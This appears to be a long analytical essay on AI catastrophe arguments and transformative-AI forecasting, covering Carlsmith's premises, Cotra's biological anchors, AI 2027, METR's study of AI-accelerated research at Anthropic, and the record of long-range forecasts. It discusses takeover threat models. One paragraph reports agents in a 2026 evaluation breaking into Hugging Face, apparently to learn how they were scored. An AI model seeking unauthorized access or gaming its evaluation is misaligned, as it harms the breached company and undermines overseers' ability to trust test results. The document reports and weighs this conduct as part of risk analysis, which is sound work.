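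*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* explains how listing many routes to an outcome can make it seem too likely. If someone lists ten independent ways for AI to cause a catastrophe and gives each a 5% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the right figure for each is 1%, the total is under 10%. A person who is reluctant to say "1%" can therefore make a danger look too large by listing enough routes to it. Listing many stages that must all occur can have the opposite effect if the person is reluctant to say "99%".

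### One model or several

Karnofsky uses the term "sequence thinking" for reasoning like Carlsmith's. In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), he contrasts it with cluster thinking, in which people weigh the conclusions of several perspectives against each other. A family deciding whether to buy a house would be using sequence thinking if they made a spreadsheet of prices, rents and interest rates and did whatever it implied. With cluster thinking, they would weigh the spreadsheet against the surveyor's doubts and the experience of friends who bought nearby.

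The two styles differ most when one line of reasoning produces an extreme answer. If the spreadsheet implies that the house will make the family extremely rich, a sequence thinker who can find no error in it buys the house. A cluster thinker limits how much any single uncertain argument can count, so they give the spreadsheet no more weight than they would if it showed a modest profit.

Karnofsky sees strengths in both sequence thinking and cluster thinking. He writes in the GiveWell post that sequence thinkers often ask naive questions about an unfamiliar subject but eventually understand it more deeply. He says cluster thinkers often have sensible beliefs about subjects they know little about, but their beliefs improve less as they learn more.

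Carlsmith mixes the two. He multiplies his six credences, but he also tries to allow for two doubts about the whole exercise. One is that visions of the future as specific as his usually turn out wrong. The other is that most of his friends and colleagues worry about AI, which probably affects his judgment in ways he can't easily correct.

Cluster thinking protects well against a long argument with a hidden mistake, but it makes people slow to accept that something unprecedented is about to happen. A villager who weighed the height of the reservoir against centuries without a flood would make a serious error. He should trust the argument because anybody can check it by measuring the church. It is reasonable to give other perspectives more weight when an argument depends on the chance that a future AI would seek power, because no one can measure that chance.

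### Is the outcome an easy call?

Yudkowsky and Soares claim in their 2025 book that an end state is sometimes easy to predict even when the path to it is not. They compare humanity to a beginner playing chess against a grandmaster. If the analogy holds, splitting the forecast into stages makes it look harder than it is, because the stages describe only one of many paths to the same result.

Some end states are easy to predict. Nobody can follow the molecules in a hot cup of tea, but the tea will be at room temperature by evening because the heat has spread out in nearly every arrangement the molecules could reach. Yudkowsky and Soares make the equivalent claim about superintelligence, that nearly any goals it might end up with would lead it to kill everyone. But developers train an AI and try to correct it when it misbehaves, rather than choosing its goals at random from all the possible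 ones. Yudkowsky and Soares think training gives developers too little control over the result, so their prediction depends on something like Carlsmith's third premise, which he considers less likely than not.

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems with a wide variety of goals would seek power. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad raises five challenges to such proofs. One of the models he examines is by Soares and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. Even a sound proof about most goals would not establish which goals training produces.

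The chess analogy also depends on the two sides being opponents. It best supports Carlsmith's fifth premise, that people would lose a struggle against AI systems that had already turned against them, but gives no reason to expect that struggle to begin. Chess players also start with equal forces, whereas people would start with control of the power stations and the armies. Even a grandmaster might well lose to a good amateur if he played without his queen and both rooks.

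Carlsmith raises a similar doubt about a popular comparison with chimpanzees, whose fate humans control, apparently because humans are more intelligent. He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Perhaps a large enough gap in intelligence would overcome any starting advantage. But chess players know how much a gap in skill matters because they have the results of many games, and nobody has comparable results for a contest between humanity and a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares have shown that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it, but not that the outcome of this contest is easy to predict.

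### Arguments that nobody has tested

Many empiricists object to relying on untested concepts. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) observes that nobody has seen an intelligence explosion in the sixty years since Good proposed the idea, despite hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. It also argues that people still control the important choices in training AI systems.

The sixty years are weaker evidence than they seem. Good described what would follow once a machine surpassed people at designing machines, and for nearly all of that time no machine came close. The claim about human control is also becoming less true. Ord lists cases in which AI has helped write the code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them, though people still direct most of the work.

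The empiricists have a better case against the concepts used in these arguments. Researchers can measure a chip's speed or a chess program's rating, but they have no agreed measure of the general intelligence that would grow rapidly in an intelligence explosion. Carlsmith concedes that he has not defined his premises precisely enough for a prediction market. For example, two people could watch the same AI system acquire more computing power than its task required and disagree about whether it was seeking power.

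Still, events could count against Carlsmith's argument long before 2070. If companies used highly capable AI agents for decades and the agents rarely sought power in harmful ways, his fourth premise would look much less likely. The fifth premise is much harder to test, since the clearest evidence for it would be the catastrophe. Empiricists are right that assigning a probability to that premise depends mostly on judgment, but deciding to ignore it also depends mostly on judgment.

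In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's investigation found that about 700 agents had joined in, apparently to learn how the evaluation was scoring them. The incident supports Carlsmith's third premise, because useful agents sought access that nobody had authorized. It supports his fourth more weakly, because the agents were in a test and did far less than a trillion dollars of damage. It provides almost no evidence about the fifth and sixth, since breaking into a company to understand a test is very different from permanently taking power from humanity.

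## Models that put a date on transformative AI

Carlsmith's argument uses a single cutoff date, 2070, which is little help to a minister deciding what to fund next year. Some forecasters have therefore built models that give a probability for each year. The forecasters extend a measured trend, use an analogy or a definition to decide what level it must reach for AI to be transformative, and rely on judgment where they lack data.

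### Brains as a yardstick

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, built the model that shaped this debate for several years. She counted AI as transformative if it would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast once people used it wherever it was profitable. Karnofsky summarizes her method as estimating the cost of training an AI as big as a human brain to do the hardest human tasks, and when somebody could afford to try.

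Nobody knows how much computing such training would need, so Cotra took several estimates from biology, which she called anchors. The lowest is the computing a brain does as a person grows up. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs 10²⁴ in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. The highest, about 10⁴¹ operations, is the computing done by all the nervous systems that evolved on the way to humans. She gave most of the weight to estimates in between, for which she assumed a network the size of a brain and used experience with smaller networks to guess how much training it would need.

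A simplified version with round numbers shows how an anchor becomes a date. Suppose the training would take 10³⁵ operations with the methods of 2020. OpenAI had used about 3 × 10²³ to train GPT-3, so the gap was about 38 doublings. Suppose also that the price of computing halves every two and a half years, that better algorithms halve the computing required in the same time, and that spending on the largest training run doubles every two years. Together these provide

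1/2.5 + 1/2.5 + 1/2 = 1.3 doublings a year,

so closing the gap takes about 29 years, until 2049. Cotra used a range for each number and assumed that spending would level off at about 1% of a large country's annual output. She then combined the results for all the anchors into a probability for every year.

Cotra's median date for transformative AI was about 2050. Karnofsky read the same model as giving about a 50% chance by 2055 and 80% by 2100. In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040, partly because she now had in mind AI that could automate research and development, which may be easier than automating everything. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revised again, only seven weeks after making her forecasts for the year.

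Yudkowsky's main objection, in his essay on biology-inspired timelines, was that the anchors are arbitrary, because brains and computers use their resources so differently that the amount one needs is no guide to the amount the other needs. He pointed out that the roboticist Hans Moravec had used similar reasoning in 1988 to predict human-level AI by about 2010. Somebody in 1890 could have tried to predict the date of the first aeroplane by working out when engines would match the muscles of a very large bird. Engine power did matter, but the Wright brothers also had to learn to steer, and nobody could have worked out from a bird's muscles when they would manage it.

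The arbitrariness would be tolerable to someone who only wanted to know whether to expect transformative AI this century. In the simplified version, a requirement a million times smaller gives 2034 and one a million times larger gives 2065, so a trillionfold difference moves the date by about 31 years (or more, if spending levels off). But the calculation assumes that enough computing will produce transformative AI once algorithms have improved at the usual rate, and Yudkowsky denied that anyone knew this. Companies have already passed the lowest anchor, 10²⁴ operations, without transforming the economy.

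### Doublings that get shorter

AI 2027, the scenario that some of Popper's followers attacked, came out in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was its lead author, and the forecaster Eli Lifland worked on the timeline. They measured progress by METR's time horizon instead of by comparison with a brain. They estimated the current horizon, how quickly it was doubling, and the horizon that a "superhuman coder" would need, meaning an AI that could do the work of a leading company's best programmers faster and more cheaply. They then added time for the difference between benchmark tasks and real work.

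They also gave a lot of weight to the possibility that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, because long tasks may have a lot in common. A person who can manage a two-year project can probably manage a four-year one, while going from one-minute tasks to two-hour tasks requires several new skills. If AI ever becomes able to do tasks of any length, its horizon must at some point stop doubling at a fixed rate and grow much faster.

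A physicist who blogs under the name titotal objected in June 2025 that this assumption largely determines the answer. If the first doubling takes T months, n doublings take

T + 0.9T + 0.9²T + … = 10T(1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

If T is five months, ten doublings take 33 months and thirty take 48, compared with 50 and 150 at a constant rate. Under the shrinking rule, no number of doublings can take more than 50 months, so a forecaster could start from a horizon of a tiny fraction of a second and still get superhuman coders within a few years. Such a forecast depends far more on the assumed shrinkage than on the measurements, and titotal thought that too little reason had been given to believe in the shrinkage.

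Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead have since conceded much of this. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they write that people disagree strongly about how far doubling times will shrink, which can lead to vastly different predictions, and that nobody knows what horizon would be long enough, or whether any finite one would be. Lifland distrusted the original model from the start. It gave a date of December 2028 for the superhuman coder, but his own median was 2030, which he now thinks looks more accurate.

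In August the AI Futures Project, the group that published AI 2027, preferred a different measure, coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. A programmer with no help from AI has an uplift of 1, so the forecasters track the uplift minus 1 and assume it doubles at a steady rate. Their target is an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift needed at 20. On those estimates, the uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in spring 2028.

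The predicted date still depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured well. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4, and the forecasters derived a doubling time of three and a half months from the company's surveys. Those figures give spring 2027. Kokotajlo's lower bound for the uplift was 1.04, based on an experiment by METR, and with his other numbers it gives spring 2030. A reader of the August post raised the deeper problem that speeding up a programmer, even a hundredfold, does not show that the AI could do anything without the programmer.

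The forecasters also extrapolated AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that uplift, revenue and time horizon gave basically the same date. But the same people chose the inputs for all three and put them into the same larger model. They acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming what they already believed, so the agreement is much weaker evidence than if three separate teams had reached it.

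### Marking the scenario against events

People can check a detailed scenario along the way, which is an advantage over a bare date. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. By August the project put the figure at 70–90%. At 75% of the pace, the automated coder that AI 2027 placed at the start of 2027 would arrive in mid-2027.

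The forecasters graded their own predictions, and some of their choices affect the result. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have raised February's grade from about 65% to 75%. For August, they dropped some older predictions. They also acknowledge clear misses. The scenario had China merging its AI projects into one national effort in mid-2026, which has not happened, and the leading American companies are less secure than their fictional counterpart. The section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", was much more accurate.

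Events can lag behind the AI 2027 scenario without showing that its writers expected transformative AI too soon. Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the group started writing. By publication, Kokotajlo expected transformative AI to take longer, and 2027 had become an illustrative early date.

Kokotajlo's estimates then moved earlier again. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimates of how long METR's horizon was taking to double, from five and a half months to about four, mostly because of data. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need (at an 80% success rate) from three years to one because the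 model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so his new median reflects that impression as well as the data.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

The largest revision came in November, after METR's study of Anthropic. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about fifteen of its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes their main measurement: scores on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If AI caused about 80% of the extra speed, as METR tentatively estimates, it has raised the pace of progress to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7 times what it would have been.

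METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This counts against the view that spending on training compute explains it, though spending on staff and experiments could still have contributed.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other ways of analyzing the same benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's warning that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later acceleration. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts METR's conclusion but notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that the rate had not changed apart from one jump. The case for a lasting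 acceleration therefore depends on models that outsiders cannot test.

In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model reported a far larger effect, saying they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR treats this as very weak evidence, and it had already criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its framing. Even if that figure were accurate, the company would not be 12 times as fast, because of the bottlenecks that Thorstad describes. If coding takes up half of a researcher's time, making it instantaneous can at most double the number of experiments she runs. The same kind of limit comes up in a discussion of a post by METR's Thomas Kwa about how much can be inferred about the speed of research from a jump in code output.

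AI could be speeding up research without setting off an intelligence explosion. If AI makes research 1.7 times as fast and the speedup then stays constant, five years of work take about three. The acceleration sustains itself only if the gains from better models outpace the growing difficulty of research (λ greater than β in Ord's model), and METR's study measures neither. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it is not confident in its assessment. People still direct the research, and AI mostly assists them.

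METR did find signs that AI would soon do more of the work alone. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, though it thinks they may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. But if AI's performance on real research inside OpenAI is improving much more slowly than its benchmark scores, as Naam's finding suggests, a faster rise in benchmark scores at Anthropic may not indicate much progress in the research needed to sustain the loop.

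METR's result greatly surprised Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI.

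They reached that date partly by going back to their simulations and keeping only the ones that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. Also requiring the simulations to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May gave a later date. Extrapolating from the staff's own reports of their productivity gave mid-2028, and most of the simpler methods gave the second half of 2027. They published quickly and warned that the modeling might contain mistakes.

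Forecasters should change their minds when something happens that they gave a 4% chance, but the event here is an estimate, and METR would not be surprised if the total acceleration were 1.3 instead of 2. If AI accounted for four-fifths of that smaller acceleration, its speed-up would be about 1.24, which would have surprised forecasters much less. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a skeptic who complains that the public version of METR's report "is missing too much", because Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence. thezvi's *Quickly, There’s No Time* puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little under 50%, which seems easier to defend than treating it as the likely outcome.

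### Different dates for different things

Forecasts of "AGI" now range from next year to the next century, but many predict different events. Metaculus, a site where thousands of people post forecasts, has one question about "weakly general" AI, which must pass several tests, including a version of the Turing test. Another question is about a system that must also assemble a complicated model car. The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of experts about AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical job. AI Impacts surveyed thousands of AI researchers in 2023, and Sarma and colleagues report the results in their RAND review. The figures for Ord and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, come from Forethought's *Broad Timelines*.

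| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures (November 2026) | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human ones, with no deliberate slowdown | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures (November 2026) | AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with no deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus (July 2026) | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
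| Metaculus (July 2026) | General AI, including the model car | October 2032 |
| Ord (2026) | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and that doubles the rate of technological progress | Median 2038 |
| Erdil | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |
| AI Impacts (2023) | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | Median 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute (spring 2026) | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical job | Median 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
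| AI Impacts (2023) | Machines that could take over every occupation | Median 2116 |

Metaculus's two dates are four years apart because one test is harder than the other. The Forecasting Research Institute's date is conditional on most of its panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. The panel gives that an 80% chance, so its answers imply roughly a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% chance by 2050.

The 69-year gap between the two AI Impacts answers is harder to explain. Sarma and colleagues attribute it to the second question requiring businesses to have adopted the machines. But researchers answering either question were told to consider feasibility, not adoption. If machines could do every task more cheaply than people, they could presumably do every occupation too. The researchers probably had not thought hard about how the questions fitted together, so there is reason to put little weight on either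 median.

AI Futures and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel both forecast when AI will be able to do essentially all office work. AI Futures also requires AI to beat the top experts, yet its forecasters think there may be an even chance of this by the end of 2027, more than two decades before the panel's median. Since AI Futures has the stricter definition, definitions can't explain the gap. The panel answered before METR's study, and AI Futures assumes that nobody slows down, but these differences probably don't account for twenty years. The two groups disagree about the world, particularly about how far AI's success at programming and research will carry over to everything else.

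### How long the world takes to change

Some of the disagreement is about how quickly AI will change the economy once the technology works. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that the change will take decades, as it did with electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors, a change that took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to be just as slow to reorganize around AI, and slower still in fields such as medicine, where mistakes can kill people.

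This has no effect on the date if transformative AI is defined by what AI can do, but it could add decades under Karnofsky's original definition, which requires the change to have happened. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore agree with a company about what its AI will be able to do in 2028 and still expect a change comparable to the industrial revolution to come much later, if at all.

AI sales have grown much faster than the comparison with electricity would suggest. Anthropic's annualized revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, and its programming tool Claude Code was earning $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. But a company can pay for a tool long before reorganizing its work around it, so revenue shows that AI is spreading but not how much it has changed the way companies work.

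AI research is probably the field where their argument is weakest. An AI company can start using its own model on the day it finishes training, because it needs no regulator's approval and its staff already know how to use it. If a feedback loop starts there, slow adoption by hospitals and insurers won't delay it, though it would still delay many of the benefits. The loop itself might have to wait for power stations and chip factories, which slower industries build.

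### Wide ranges

Ord thinks most people should hold broad timelines instead of arguing for short or long ones. His own 80% interval for transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years. He argues that well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range, since that would mean assuming nearly everyone else is wrong. Many of the forecasters give wide ranges themselves. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top experts at nearly everything, but gave only a 27% chance that it would happen by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to beyond 2050.

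This helps explain why people can argue about timelines even when their forecasts agree. One person may say that AI could transform the world within three years, and another that it will more likely take ten or twenty, but both statements fit Ord's distribution.

Ord's argument from disagreement works only if the people who disagree are about equally well placed to judge. If METR's researchers saw decisive evidence at Anthropic, someone who has not seen it should move towards their view instead of giving every expert the same weight. But researchers at both METR and Anthropic are quite unsure how to interpret that evidence. Ord chose his median of 2038 before METR reported. The report seems a good reason to move the median earlier, but hardly a reason to give up the long tail.

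Sarma and colleagues reach a similar view in their RAND review, which compares surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. They find that even experts with the same employer, background and evidence can disagree widely about when transformative AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. They recommend that independent teams test the most influential models, as titotal did with AI 2027. They also recommend that governments decide in advance which events would make them reconsider, such as AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

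They also find that estimates from all these methods have moved earlier, and think this strengthens the signal because the methods are independent. The methods are not fully independent, though, because the people who answer surveys, bet in prediction markets and choose the inputs for models all watch the same products come out and read many of the same forecasts. If estimates from several methods move together after an impressive release, they may all be responding to that one piece of evidence.

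## How long-range forecasts have turned out

Nobody can score today's forecasts of transformative AI yet, but many older forecasts that looked decades ahead have now reached their dates. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to find out how accurate such forecasts had been, so that Open Philanthropy would know how far to rely on its own. He noticed that supporters of long-range forecasting usually cite a few striking successes and skeptics a few embarrassing failures, so he looked instead for large collections of forecasts that somebody had checked systematically. He found only a few, all with serious defects, and a new study he commissioned had many of the same defects.

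### Why the record is hard to read

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964, a forecaster predicted that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but didn't say how often a forecast had to be right to count as reliable. Another prediction from that year was that a central data store with "wide access" would exist by 1991. If "wide access" means thousands of users, this came true decades earlier than if it means billions. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. In 1980, a forecaster predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but the researchers who tried to check this found no count for that exact year and had to guess.

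Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration.

The most serious gap is usually the lack of a baseline, the score a simple method would have got on the same questions. Someone in Cairo who predicts a dry day every morning in July will almost always be right, but this takes no forecasting skill. Without a baseline, nobody can tell a skilled forecaster from one who chose easy questions. Muehlhauser adds that even for the most famous forecasting exercises, nobody involved seems to have gone back to check the results, so the forecasters had little reason to be careful.

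One of those exercises was *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. It lists a hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright asked eight experts to rate the accuracy of each one on a five-point scale. By their average ratings, about 45% of the predictions were accurate. The best included satellite broadcasts direct to people's homes and widespread business use of computers. The worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

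Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, concludes that they were hugely overconfident. He considers the kinder reading that they only meant most of the innovations had a good chance. But they also gave a second list of "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1:5 and 5:1 correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so they must have given the first hundred more than 83%. If they gave each of them 90%, their Brier score was

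0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 ≈ 0.45,

which is much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% to everything.

Karnofsky interprets the same result differently in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He agrees that Kahn and Wiener were too sure of themselves, but thinks that getting 45% of a list of interesting predictions right shows some foresight. The two judgments are compatible. A reader in 1967 who lowered every probability in the book to 50% would have had a reasonably calibrated list, but still would not have known which predictions would come true.

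### Were past futurists any good?

Karnofsky wanted to test long-range forecasting without selecting people who became famous for being right. He asked Arb Research to score the nonfiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their science fiction. Arb went through about a third of their nonfiction, and Karnofsky looked at the predictions about events at least thirty years ahead.

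The software engineer Dan Luu ran a rival test, in which he strictly graded the predictions of everyone on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. They had all done so badly that he added a few people he remembered as being accurate.

| Forecaster | Scores used by | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Clarke | Karnofsky | 47% of 277 |
| Asimov | Karnofsky | 44% of 52 |
| Heinlein | Karnofsky | 32% of 60 |
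| Patrick Dixon, futurist | Luu | 10% |
| Ray Kurzweil | Luu | 7% |
| Michio Kaku, physicist | Luu | 3% |
| Steve Yegge, programmer | Luu | 50% of 9 |
| Bryan Caplan, economist | Luu | 100% of 23 |

Karnofsky's percentages leave out predictions that were too ambiguous to judge. On the predictions that Arb considered difficult, Clarke got 58% right and Asimov 48%, but Heinlein got only one out of seventeen. Asimov wrote in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones, but he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road.

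Part of the disagreement is about how to score near misses. Volunteers rated 105 predictions that Kurzweil had made in 1999 about 2019, on a scale from "true" through "weakly true" to "false". Karnofsky grouped the weak ratings with the strong ones and found nearly three false ratings for every true one. He judges the wider record that includes this result to be somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine". Luu thinks anything short of "true" should count as false. He averaged the ratings for each prediction and found that only three predictions rounded to "true". *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, a reply to Luu's post, argues that averages give a few eccentric raters too much influence. Fourteen predictions had "true" as their most common rating. The reply also points out that a prediction made in 1960 about 2010 is technically wrong if the event happens in 2011, but not in the same way as a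 prediction that never comes true.

Luu's strict marking is better for deciding whether to believe a futurist who speaks with certainty, while Karnofsky's is better for finding out whether futurists knew anything at all. Neither has a baseline, so we can't tell from either how much skill the forecasts took. Caplan's perfect score shows why a baseline matters, because he got it by waiting for other people to make rash claims and betting against them.

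Luu's explanation of why the futurists failed is more useful than his percentages. They tended to apply one big idea to every subject and to know little about those subjects. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year, and that within ten years they would gain more than a year every year. The actual annual gain in the United States was about 0.2 years. Dixon correctly foresaw that phone lines would get much cheaper, but he misjudged how people would respond, concluding that families would install lots of them. Yegge and the Microsoft executives whom Luu praises knew their industry in detail. But Luu chose them because he remembered them as accurate, so we can't infer from them how often people with detailed knowledge are wrong.

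Karnofsky and Luu both noticed that many of the successful predictions were modest. Karnofsky observes that many of Clarke's correct predictions amounted to saying that progress wouldn't be too exciting. Luu contrasts Yegge, who predicted several moderate changes, with the futurists, who predicted many revolutionary ones and got few of them right. Transformative AI would be about as revolutionary as a change can be, so this is a reason for caution about forecasts of it.

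Karnofsky thinks today's AI forecasts deserve more trust than Asimov's because people have spent thousands of hours on them, compared evidence and stated probabilities. He argues that even forecasts no better than Asimov's would be good enough to take seriously the idea that this century could be the most important in history. Luu replies that stating probabilities doesn't help much if forecasters still use futurists' methods. Both are partly right, since the models of transformative AI were built much more carefully than Asimov's predictions about hovering cars but still rest partly on guesses.

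### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

Philip Tetlock wrote that there was no evidence that anyone could predict geopolitics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the obvious and the occasional lucky guess. People often cite his earlier research for the claim that expert accuracy falls to chance after five years. Muehlhauser checked the figures and found that accuracy had fallen towards chance, but by less than he had assumed. The research contained almost no results for longer-range forecasts, because the dates they covered had not yet arrived.

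*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, scored forecasts that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the chance that each of about twenty countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power and test a weapon. In 1997 they also judged whether forty borders would change or regions break away. The researchers chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. Over 25 years, the event in question happened for 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions.

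In forecasts about nuclear weapons, experts who had studied the subject professionally were more accurate than well-educated generalists, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. In forecasts about borders, the experts scored 0.097 and the generalists 0.092, a difference too small to be meaningful. Error grew about 2.5 times faster for borders than for nuclear weapons, by roughly 0.005 rather than 0.002 for each extra year ahead.

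These scores look better than they are, because most of the events never happened. Giving every 25-year nuclear question a zero chance would have scored 0.12. A forecaster who knew the base rate, 12%, and gave that probability to every country would have scored about 0.105. The experts did much better, scoring about 0.05. On borders, a forecaster who knew the base rate would have scored 0.17, and both groups scored about 0.15.

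The nuclear experts' advantage came mostly from knowing which countries to worry about. Both groups were well calibrated, but when experts gave a country more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that the experts were asking fairly simple questions, such as whether a country had a weapons program, whether it felt that its survival was at stake, and whether anyone could talk it out of building a bomb.

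Many of the forecasters tended to raise their estimates too little as the period got longer, though the nuclear experts came closest to the correct figures. If a country has a 20% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The same mistake would lead people to underestimate small yearly risks over long periods, such as a 1% annual chance of nuclear war, which comes to 63% over a century.

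The researchers acknowledge the study's weaknesses. The samples are tiny, and the participants rushed, spending about a minute on each country. The scale went up in steps of 0.1, and the researchers told participants to answer zero for any chance below 0.05, so 65% of all answers were zero. A skeptic could also object that the researchers picked easy questions in a calm period.

Another weakness is that the statistical test of the nuclear experts' advantage uses 126 scores, one for each question and period, but only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status. The experts clearly did well on those three, and they raised fewer false alarms about the rest. This is quite good evidence that long-range skill is possible, but much weaker evidence about how common it is. The border questions suggest that it doesn't come automatically with expertise.

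AI resembles both subjects in some ways. A country that wants a bomb has to build reactors or centrifuges, and experts can watch it do so. AI companies' computing power and spending are similarly visible, and the companies are open about what they are trying to build. But no one knows that superintelligence is possible or roughly what it would take, whereas nuclear experts in 1997 knew both things about the bomb because several countries had already made one.

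### The best score before a disaster

Tetlock also asked the 1997 group to estimate the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The nuclear experts gave 5% for the next ten years and 11% for the next 25. Non-experts gave 13% and 18%. Nobody used one, so the experts' Brier score was better, 0.01 against 0.06. Tetlock and his colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the experts' score would have been worse, 0.85 against 0.73.

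As long as a catastrophe doesn't happen, whoever gave it the lowest probability will have the best score. If it does happen, the Brier score penalizes that person only slightly more than others who also gave it a low probability. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.980 and 0.998 (lower is better), which are almost the same. Tetlock and his colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for such questions. This score is −ln(f), where f is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so the two would score 4.6 and 6.9. The larger gap gives forecasters a better reason to think hard about the difference between 1% and 0.1%.

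### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Tetlock helped run a much larger exercise between June and October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy in short-range tournaments) and 89 experts, mostly on particular threats such as AI, pandemics or nuclear war. They forecast short-range events and the chance of human extinction by 2100, and the organizers rewarded them for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy.

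Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run. After four months of discussion, neither group had changed the other's views much. If the participants had weighed the evidence impartially, their forecasts would probably have converged, since each group had learned what the other knew. Karger and his colleagues suggest that people instead looked for evidence that confirmed what they thought, and did so more freely when nobody would be able to check the answer for decades. They point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the long range, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

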